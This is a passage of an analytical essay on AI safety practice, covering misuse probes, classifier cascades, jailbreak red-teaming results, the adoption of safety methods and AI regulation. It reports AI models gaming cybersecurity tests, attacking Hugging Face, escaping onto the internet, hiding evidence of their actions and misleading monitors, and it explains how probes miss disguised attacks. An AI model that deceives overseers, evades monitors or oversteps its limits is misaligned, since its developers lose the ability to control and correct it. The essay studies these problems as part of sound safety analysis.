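Choosing a threshold means judging how many false alarms are worth one caught attack. Google's researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error. Because attacks are very rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless question about security less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

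In an earlier version, the researchers gave missed attacks only a fifth as much weight. The selected design then wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of ordinary short requests instead of 0.7 per cent, but it missed 17 per cent of short harmful requests instead of 9 per cent. They decided that 17 per cent was too many.

A cascade eases this tradeoff by passing only the doubtful cases to a classifier that uses more compute. Google's version has two thresholds. Requests with a probe score below the lower threshold go through, and the system flags those with a score above the upper one. A language model classifies the rest.

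Pairing the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone. Google labels the setting with the lowest error as sending 8 per cent of requests to Flash, but elsewhere gives the share as about 3 per cent. If those requests are of ordinary length, the cascade costs between 3 and 8 per cent as much as running Flash on every request. Sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was right about some requests that Flash got wrong. Pairing the probe with the larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than pairing it with Flash at every level of spending.

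These comparisons have wide margins of error. On the combined measure, the error was 2.0 per cent for Flash alone and 2.6 per cent for the selected probe. The researchers state that another of their probes beats all the language models, but in their own results its error is 2.5 per cent, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. It's safer to conclude that a good probe comes close to a language model at a tiny fraction of the cost.

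The probe's weaknesses are clearer when users try to evade it. It missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 14 per cent for Flash. When a language model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash 21 per cent. The probe did better on a set of publicly known jailbreaks (methods for getting a model past its safeguards), missing 2.4 per cent compared with Flash's 8.7 per cent. The researchers say that all their methods are far from robust against determined attackers. They studied only what users send, so they don't know whether a probe could catch a harmful answer while the model is writing it.

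Google says the findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that some probes are in use, but it doesn't show whether the selected probe is among them or what happens to a request after a probe flags it.

### How Anthropic cut the cost

Anthropic arrived at a similar design by repeatedly trying to reduce the large amount of computation a safeguard needed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version, which uses classifiers trained from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. One rule might permit explaining high-school chemistry, and another might forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples to fit the rules, and these are used to train one classifier to check prompts and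 another to check answers.

About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning one that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. None of them succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with more examples of harmless requests and less strict thresholds. In automated tests of a version that covered only chemical weapons, the guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. This version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The increase in refusals is based on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations,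 so the true increase could easily be 50 per cent higher or lower. A similar system that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

The obvious way to save money was to reuse the computations of the model being guarded. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found that a linear probe detected dangerous prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size. Using such cheap detectors as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, they had not yet tested the probes against direct attacks, and warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under such attacks.

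The original design was weaker than it first seemed. Further testing found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight of the test's harmful questions, at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Part of the problem was that one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the answer. Anthropic's next version, the exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the prompt. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, but it cost 50 per cent more to run.

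The next step was a cascade, in which a small classifier checked every exchange and sent about 10 per cent to a second one that used about three times as much compute. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining compute, so it was the part to replace.

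Anthropic replaced it with a probe that reads all of the model's layers. The saving follows from a simple formula:

cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the old cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the new cascade takes about 0.055. That is roughly eight times less, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1 per cent to the compute used for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

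| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

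The probe has to check an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin the same way. Training the probe to match the label at every token will push it towards a score of 50 per cent during a shared opening, even if that opening is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by making errors count most where the probe's scores for harm are highest. They first average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight the error at each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the third gets 99.7 per cent of the weight and the harmless opening barely counts. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a single high score. This suits a live safeguard, because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

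On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, the probe almost matched the separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier had fewer mistakes in common than the two classifiers did. This is an example of Nanda's argument for combining imperfect methods. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason to have a second classifier help decide whether to refuse a request.

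### Did the cheaper system stay secure?

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that gets useful answers to more than five of the eight harmful questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight.

This is encouraging, but the number of weaknesses is too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would turn up one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Some of the questions and rewards also differed between rounds. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

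The evidence suggests that Anthropic made the safeguard much cheaper without making it noticeably easier to break. The lower cost may matter more for adoption than an improvement in security would have.

### What a false alarm costs

Out of 10 million exchanges, a system with a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent interrupts 38,000, and one with a rate of 0.05 per cent interrupts 5,000. The prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic would have interrupted 4.4 million.

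Nearly all the people interrupted have done nothing wrong. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is dangerous, or 100 of the 10 million, and the safeguard catches 95 of them. Then about 1 in 400 interruptions stops something dangerous if there are 38,000 interruptions, and about 1 in 53 does if there are 5,000. The real rate of dangerous requests is unknown, but as long as it is low, the false-alarm rate will matter much more to customers than the share of attacks caught.

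A product team notices the interruptions immediately, through complaints and lost customers, while the benefit is preventing a catastrophe that probably wouldn't have happened that month anyway. The team also pays for the computing. If a service costs $100 million a year to run, a 23.7 per cent overhead adds $23.7 million, and a 1 per cent overhead adds $1 million. Executives might accept either bill if they thought the danger was great enough, but they are much less likely to argue about the smaller one. They are also less likely to switch the safeguard off when a competitor cuts its prices.

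The probe reduced the cost of computing but did not cause the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, most of which came earlier. Anthropic's newer version of the original design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic in the company's own measurements, and the two systems just before the probe-based one refused less than it did. On 10 million exchanges, the cascade without a probe would have caused 3,600 interruptions, 1,400 fewer than the probe-based system. The two percentages also measure slightly different things, since 0.38 is the increase in refusals across sampled conversations and 0.05 is the share of all queries refused.

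### From shadow deployment to live traffic

The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a safeguard runs on real traffic and records what it would have refused, but users still get their answers. Anthropic's summary calls this month "deployment", which could suggest that the system was already blocking requests. A shadow test measures false alarms and costs well, but it can't show how customers react to refusals or how attackers adapt once the safeguard starts to stop them.

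Some later evidence of live use comes from NeuralTrust, a company that sells security for AI systems. It reports that Claude Opus 5 uses the same basic design against a different danger, cyber misuse, with a probe that screens the activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. This account is second-hand and NeuralTrust has an interest in the subject, but the account is specific and fits Anthropic's published research. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it runs safeguards of this general kind. Its plan for guarding against the most dangerous misuse includes real-time classifiers, and its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains how security professionals can apply for special access.

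Such exemptions also reduce the harm from false alarms. The most suspicious-looking requests often come from people who work in security, and according to NeuralTrust, those who pass the checks can have some of the blocks lifted. Users at every level of access can also have Opus 5 search source code for weaknesses, because programmers need to find the faults in their own work. A better probe would not remove the need for these decisions about what to block.

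If the account of Opus 5 is right, probes went from a laboratory comparison to a flagship product in well under two years. Academic researchers had been training probes for much longer, but adoption was quick once a company had an expensive safeguard that a probe could make cheaper. Keeping up with new models is fairly easy. A new model has different activations, so it needs a new probe, but the developer can train one by running the same labelled texts through the new model.

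### Does a probe count as interpretability?

Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research. But designers can build a probe without knowing which features it relies on or how the model uses them. If the probe flags a harmless chemistry question, they can't learn why from its weights.

If interpretability means explaining or predicting what a model does, a misuse probe is a borderline case. It predicts whether an exchange is harmful, which is mostly a fact about the text rather than the model, and it doesn't explain the model's behaviour. It seems fair to call probes a shallow form of interpretability, as long as nobody counts their success as progress towards understanding how models think.

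The probes' success supports the practical approach that DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have adopted. The probes had a clear task and were much cheaper than the alternative, and no one had to explain the model before using them. They also provide information that a text classifier misses, which weakens the objection that looking inside a model adds nothing once a developer can read its inputs and outputs.

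Anthropic makes the stronger claim that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Google's results support this for known jailbreaks but not for newly disguised requests, which got past the selected probe twice as often as they got past Flash. The advantage probably depends on the attack and how similar it is to the training examples.

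Detecting a deceptive model is much harder than detecting a dangerous request. People know what a dangerous request looks like, so developers can have a language model write thousands of them. Developers have no comparable supply of examples in which a capable model is known to be hiding a goal of its own.

A cascade may also be less useful against deception. It works against misuse because the second classifier can usually detect from the text whether a suspicious exchange is dangerous. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview wrote code to hide evidence of its actions, it added a comment giving an innocent reason for it. A probe might have flagged that step, but a second classifier reading only the text could easily have cleared it.

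## How do safety methods get from research into practice, and what holds them back?

Developers tend to adopt a safety method quickly when it solves a problem they already have. Probes did this by making an expensive safeguard cheap. A method that works can still go unused if most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Many of the ideas come from universities and small research programmes, but only the developers can use them on the most capable models.

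### Why the developer has to run the tool

For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, the developer controls access to the internals that white-box tools need. An outside researcher who invented a perfect lie detector could publish it, but couldn't run it on a model about to be released without the developer's permission. The developer also has the training data, which can help explain what a tool finds. Anthropic's researchers confirmed why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian by searching that data for badly translated examples. A finding delays a release only if the people in charge of the release act on it.

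Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception. A company that builds a product on Llama can run any tool it likes on the model without asking Meta. But most outsiders can study the weights only after Meta has released them, and by then nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

The usual reply is that academics still matter because they supply the ideas. The Gemini probes are a good test of this, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits the earlier designs it built on. The linear probe comes from a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The attention probe comes from a 2025 study led by Subhash Kantamneni, then at MIT, with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among the co-authors. Alex McKenzie and colleagues at LASR Labs, a research programme in London, worked with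 university researchers on taking the highest of many averages over short spans of text. The probe Google selected combines this method with the attention probe's weighting.

The main parts of the design were public before Google put them together. But the researchers who published them had no access to Gemini's activations or traffic, so only Google could find out that the parts didn't yet work on its product. Its tests on very long inputs showed how badly the existing probes failed. Google's team then combined the parts and worked out a way to update an attention probe with little computation as each new token arrives. The reply is right about where ideas come from, but the argument for adoption mostly holds.

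Academia and industry also overlap here. Joshua Engels co-authored Kantamneni's study before he became the second author of the Gemini paper, so the attention probe may have reached Google partly through him.

### How long adoption takes

The lag between a method's first publication and its first documented use varies enormously, even in a short list:

| Method | First paper or public release | First documented use | Lag |
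|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | October 2016 | Gemini, January 2026 | 111 months |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | October 2023 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 23 months |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2026 | Audit of Claude Opus 4.6, before the paper | Below zero |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 months |
| Text watermarking | January 2023 | Gemini, May 2024 | 16 months |
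| Inspect | May 2024 | The UK AI Security Institute's own tests, before the release | Below zero |
| Petri | October 2025 | The institute's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before the release | Below zero |

Four of these methods lie outside interpretability. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. A text watermark slightly shifts a model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. Inspect is the UK institute's free software for running tests on models. Petri, from Anthropic, uses one AI model to hold test conversations with another, and a third to score the results.

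The estimate of how long adoption takes depends mostly on which methods go into the table. For the four methods adopted after publication, the median lag is 39 months. Including the three tools that people used before publishing them lowers the median to 16 months. If models' time horizons double every four months, they would double almost ten times in 39 months and four times in 16.

The starting dates are debatable too. Nobody had a chatbot to protect in 2016, so reluctance isn't a fair explanation for the nine years before Gemini's probes. The lag is one year if counted from January 2025, when Anthropic described the compute-heavy classifiers that probes could replace. The end dates are only the first public uses, and some methods were probably in use earlier.

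The bigger problem is that the table leaves out methods nobody ever adopted, because they have no end date. This makes adoption look faster and more certain than it is. Seven hand-picked cases can't give a reliable average, but they do show that long delays aren't inevitable, and that people who build a tool for their own work may be using it before anyone else has read about it.

### Human feedback and watermarks

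Safety methods developed in-house can also be slow to reach products. Learning from human feedback began partly as safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method together in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI took more than four years to put it into the language models it sold. Its commercial value was then obvious, because in OpenAI's tests people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

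Watermarking had no such advantage. It could help teachers and editors tell whether a machine wrote something, but many chatbot users would rather hide that. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a working watermark for about a year without releasing it. In a company survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI's other concerns included that people could remove the watermark by rewording the text, and that it could stigmatise non-native English speakers.

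Google went ahead with its own watermark, trying it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and found that users rated them about the same as ordinary ones. Two companies with similar technology made opposite decisions, and neither decision seems to have depended on whether the watermark worked. The survey question's mention of a rival matters because, if every company had added a watermark at once, most of that 30 per cent would have had no unwatermarked alternative.

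Interpretability is somewhere in between. A probe can save money, and an audit can find a training bug that the developer would want to fix anyway. But if a tool mainly gives the developer a reason to delay a profitable model, it has the same commercial problem as the watermark.

### Routes into a company

The most direct route is an in-house team. VandeHei and Allen describe Anthropic's team, which aims to understand how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety". Such a team can work on unreleased models, search the training data, and talk to the people who decide on releases. The main drawback is that it works for the company it is checking. Outsiders may also find its tools hard to reproduce.

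Safety methods also reach developers through hiring. Kantamneni, like Engels, moved from academic research on probes to work with a developer, and helped create natural language autoencoders with researchers at Anthropic. Programmes like LASR Labs give newcomers to the field a few months to finish a project, which is often enough to test one kind of probe. New employees also bring practical knowledge that is missing from papers, such as which settings tend to fail.

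Researchers can also leave. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the Gemini paper with five others, among the researchers who have recently left Google DeepMind. The probes can keep running without them, but each new model needs a new probe, and people who know why the old one worked are useful in building it.

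Open tools and open-weight models let researchers test a method before a developer has to take any risk on it. Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on Llama, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder on Gemma. Rival developers also learn from each other. One of the designs in Google's comparison came from Anthropic's 2025 work on classifiers that need little compute. A developer can reuse a method but still has to pay to train the tool on its own model, because a dictionary of features for Gemma doesn't describe Claude's activations.

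The remaining route is to buy from a specialist. Goodfire, where Nick Cammarata works, sells interpretability tools and services. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, and Potts mentions that Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of researchers that August. Its best-known commercial project is with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, which used probes built on SAE features to detect personal information in messages to its AI assistants. DeepMind's team noted an exception to the poor record of SAEs, and this project fits it because the messages were not all in English.

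Rakuten is not a frontier developer, however, and there is little public evidence that any frontier developer relies on Goodfire to audit its flagship models. An investment and a shared meeting are much weaker ties. Such audits may be hard to sell to frontier developers, which have their own researchers and would have to give an outside company access to their most valuable secret. Vendors probably have better prospects with the many businesses that run open-weight models and have no interpretability team.

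### What makes interpretability research hard to use

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* looks at the problem from the researchers' side. Eleven of its twelve authors have university posts, and the other works at Google DeepMind. The paper calls research actionable if the findings lead people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for some purpose beyond interpretability itself. The discovery behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers seems to qualify.

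The paper also grades research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers have tested that action. Saying only that a result "could inform safety research" scores low on both. The paper says that not every project needs to score high and that exploratory work others can build on is valuable, but it gives several reasons why so few projects score high.

One obstacle is researchers' incentives. Conference reviewers may accept a paper because its method is new, without asking whether the method is useful, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Researchers elsewhere in machine learning have similar incentives, but they usually have to show that a new method beats the old ones on an established benchmark, while interpretability has few benchmarks that everyone accepts.

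The evidence for this is suggestive. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. The share may be higher across the field, since papers submitted to this workshop were presumably meant to be actionable. But a single objection was enough for a paper to be counted. If three reviewers judged each paper independently, each would have had to object only about 8 per cent of the time to produce this figure. Better evidence comes from a 2024 study by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, who found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their concepts, and seldom credit them with changing how they train or evaluate models.

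The proposed remedy is to judge papers partly on their usefulness. This would probably help in universities, where careers depend on publications. It would matter less inside Anthropic or Google, where a team can have plenty of influence without publishing.

Another barrier is that researchers don't compare interpretability methods rigorously enough with simpler ones. AxBench is the paper's main example of why such comparisons matter. Researchers also tend to study how small models choose a single word, while customers use large models that write thousands of words. The remedies are to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning on realistic tasks, and to check that a fix doesn't damage the model's other abilities.

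Researchers should also repeat a result with different random starting points. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with the same design and training examples could differ a good deal just because of their starting points. They took advantage of this by training many probes and keeping the best, which also did better on new data. But a researcher comparing two methods can mistake one lucky run for a better design.

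Technical complexity stops people outside the field from using even the methods that work. An engineer who wants to use a circuit has to understand how the model works internally and learn specialised software, and may then get an answer like "layers 7 and 9 interact", which doesn't suggest what to fix. That answer is even less useful to a radiologist, who wants to know whether the model relied on something clinically relevant in the scan. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends that researchers decide who will use a finding and supply the code or instructions that person needs. It also calls for automated ways to translate technical explanations into the user's own concepts. Natural language autoencoders are a step in this direction, although an auditor has to learn when not to believe their explanations.

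The last barrier is access to closed models. Academics mostly have to study open-weight models, even when they are worried about closed ones. In-house teams don't have this problem, which may be why Anthropic uses interpretability in its audits while much of the academic work hasn't been put into practice. Other researchers can make a method work on the best open model available and hope that a developer adopts it, or get access as outside evaluators.

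These barriers reinforce one another, since a tool that nobody uses rarely gets easier to use. Kramár and colleagues got past them because they had a product to protect. This suggests that lack of access is the most important barrier to remove, at least for researchers who already want their work to be useful.

### What incidents change

Companies also adopt safeguards after something goes wrong. In spring 2026, OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks that their AI systems were trying to cheat on tests of cybersecurity skills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). In July, Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

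By early September, OpenAI had new monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools should pause the model automatically. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a similar tool that scans a model's actions during a task and blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment. In November, OpenAI described another system, called Control Room. According to Inc. Russia, it lets staff watch the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly.

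The incidents seem to have prompted much of this, since the new tools followed within weeks and address the same kind of failure. But the incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Thirty minutes is a target that the tools won't always meet. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent.

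Public descriptions of the new monitors mention models' actions but not their activations. This is unsurprising, because after an emergency a company needs a working tool within weeks and will use whatever is closest to ready. An incident can create demand for interpretability, as Lindsey says it has at Anthropic, but a tool benefits from that demand only if researchers have largely finished it beforehand.

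OpenAI also changed what it tells the public. On 16 September it said it would investigate and report cases of misalignment, meaning actions that go against what people intended, and it disclosed six. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most came from internal tests and caused no known harm, so nobody should expect a public report on each. But the six cases are a small selection, chosen by OpenAI itself.

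Going through an incident may also improve a company's published safety plans. Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit, graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that acts against them. According to the design company ZURB, OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused workloads and described the steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The grades cover only what companies publish, and a company may have a better plan than the one it publishes.

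### Safeguards on models that nobody outside can use

The model that attacked Hugging Face was running without its usual guardrails, alongside a more capable unreleased model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model, which was told to keep its benchmark results private. The model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

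Developers have a good reason to remove some guardrails internally. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, they have to test a version that won't refuse to try. The probes on Gemini and Claude are meant to protect against malicious users, not trusted employees running authorised tests. This is a reason to remove refusals and misuse filters, but not to stop monitoring what the model does. A model that refuses nothing arguably needs more monitoring.

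Alan Chan and Sam Manning, outside research fellows who have written papers with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Commercial pressure probably also works differently for internal models. Customers notice when a safeguard on a public model fails, but an unmonitored internal model bothers nobody until it does something serious.

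OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is supposed to fill this gap. Under it, OpenAI rates how dangerous a model could be, and a "High" rating should trigger protections against deceptive behavior by the model during heavy internal use. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these protections in place.

OpenAI had already been in a dispute about the same requirement. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Guidelight's chief scientist, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. Under OpenAI's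 reading, a company could keep deciding that the safeguards don't apply yet, because it can't reliably measure whether a model has reached the level that triggers them.

A safeguard can also lapse after a company has adopted it. MindStudio, which sells software for building AI applications, says Anthropic disclosed that some access to its models had lacked safety classifiers for an extended period. This account is second-hand and doesn't show that any harm followed. A company that uses classifiers may not have them switched on everywhere, and outsiders can rarely check.

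### David Robinson and the culture at OpenAI

Complaints that OpenAI neglects safety go back to at least May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as its head of alignment. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his criticism in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike helped to lead the Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control systems smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. A company can therefore set up an in-house safety team and publicly promise it resources, yet still not give it what it needs.

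David Robinson's criticism, in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, is more about habits than resources. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He told an interviewer that this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more care (transcript in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

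Robinson thinks frontier developers need the same redundancy as aviation, where if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box before a flight, other checks should catch the mistake before anyone gets hurt. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. thezvi, who quotes the essay at length, adds that to his knowledge Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either.

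Robinson's complaint is much broader than interpretability, but it applies here too. Nanda argues for white-box methods on the grounds that they may catch what other imperfect methods miss, which is an argument for redundancy. A nuclear engineer would find it normal to pay for a second check that almost never finds anything. A company that fixes problems as they appear will find it harder to justify, because interpretability is best suited to catching a model that successfully hides its goals, and that problem may not appear until it is too late to fix.

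OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company says it is working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI did pause training and delay GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives these claims some support. But they don't really answer Robinson, because he would expect a company that deals with problems as they arise to pause after an incident.

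The most persuasive support for him comes from Joshua Achiam, who stayed at OpenAI. Achiam called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", and said that practices good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success because, if further scaling is too dangerous, the company will have learned this from experience. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sensibly replied that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but that releasing a model with known flaws mostly just gets it out sooner.

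Robinson also said on Ezra Klein's podcast that alignment is a science problem and that "we don't know how" to solve it. If so, a better culture would get developers to use the tools they have and to wait when those tools aren't good enough, but it wouldn't create the tools they lack.

By November, the worry had spread well beyond the people who resigned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profits ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, so it is hard to know how common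 this behaviour is. But these employees work at companies that can check a model's activations as well as its words.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us". Companies that delay a release can lose customers to competitors that release sooner.

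## Can laws, outside auditors or customers make developers use these tools?

Outside pressure has so far led developers to disclose more and give outsiders more access, but it has rarely required them to use interpretability. The European Union's code of practice mentions access to a model's activations but leaves developers room to refuse it. Evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they had to negotiate the terms with those companies. Some customers pay for interpretability, but few seem to do so for safety reasons.

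### Was it too early for a mandate?

In his 2025 essay, Amodei opposed making companies scan their models before release, because he thought the practice was so new that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a light rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and everyone could see which behaved more responsibly. He hoped this would lead to a "race to the top".

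Such a disclosure rule imposes little burden and does no harm if the tools turn out to be poor. But a company that didn't use interpretability could comply by saying so in one sentence. Disclosure changes behaviour only if someone, such as a customer or an investor, goes elsewhere because of it. Anthropic has reported white-box findings in system cards since September 2025, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been slow to follow and still publish much less about what these tools contribute to a release.

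By 2026, a law could require something more definite. Anthropic has shown that it can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and check whether the model still behaves well, and a regulator could ask every developer for the result of that test. But nobody knows how often any white-box tool misses a flaw in a real frontier model, and in tests with planted flaws, such tools have often added little beyond what good questioning of the model reveals. I think Amodei is still right about requiring a particular scan, but less clearly right about requiring developers to let qualified outsiders examine their models.

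His view of regulation has changed. In a reply to a critic that thezvi reproduces, he points out that in June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block model releases. Officials with that power would have to decide what evidence to rely on, though his proposal doesn't require interpretability.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, already wants stronger duties. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators must now assume that a model recognises any black-box test. It recommends that outside evaluators get access to activations as a minimum standard, and that they be able to reduce a model's awareness of tests if the developer has a way to do so. They should also get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

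The main experiment behind this used OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and when they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An ordinary test would therefore have found only a little over half the rate seen with the reasoning removed. This is a good argument for deeper access, but it supports interpretability only indirectly because the researchers edited the chain of thought, not the activations. Apollo would also gain from the access it recommends.

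### What laws and codes require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains the most detailed rules. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to demand information, get access to models and order recalls only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

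The code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations. Its examples of methods include benchmarks, attempts to provoke misbehaviour and experiments on models with deliberately trained flaws, but not interpretability. It does list a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk. The most useful passage, in an appendix, says that evaluation teams need adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (logits are the raw scores from which a model picks its next word). Independent outside evaluators should get adequate access on the same basis.

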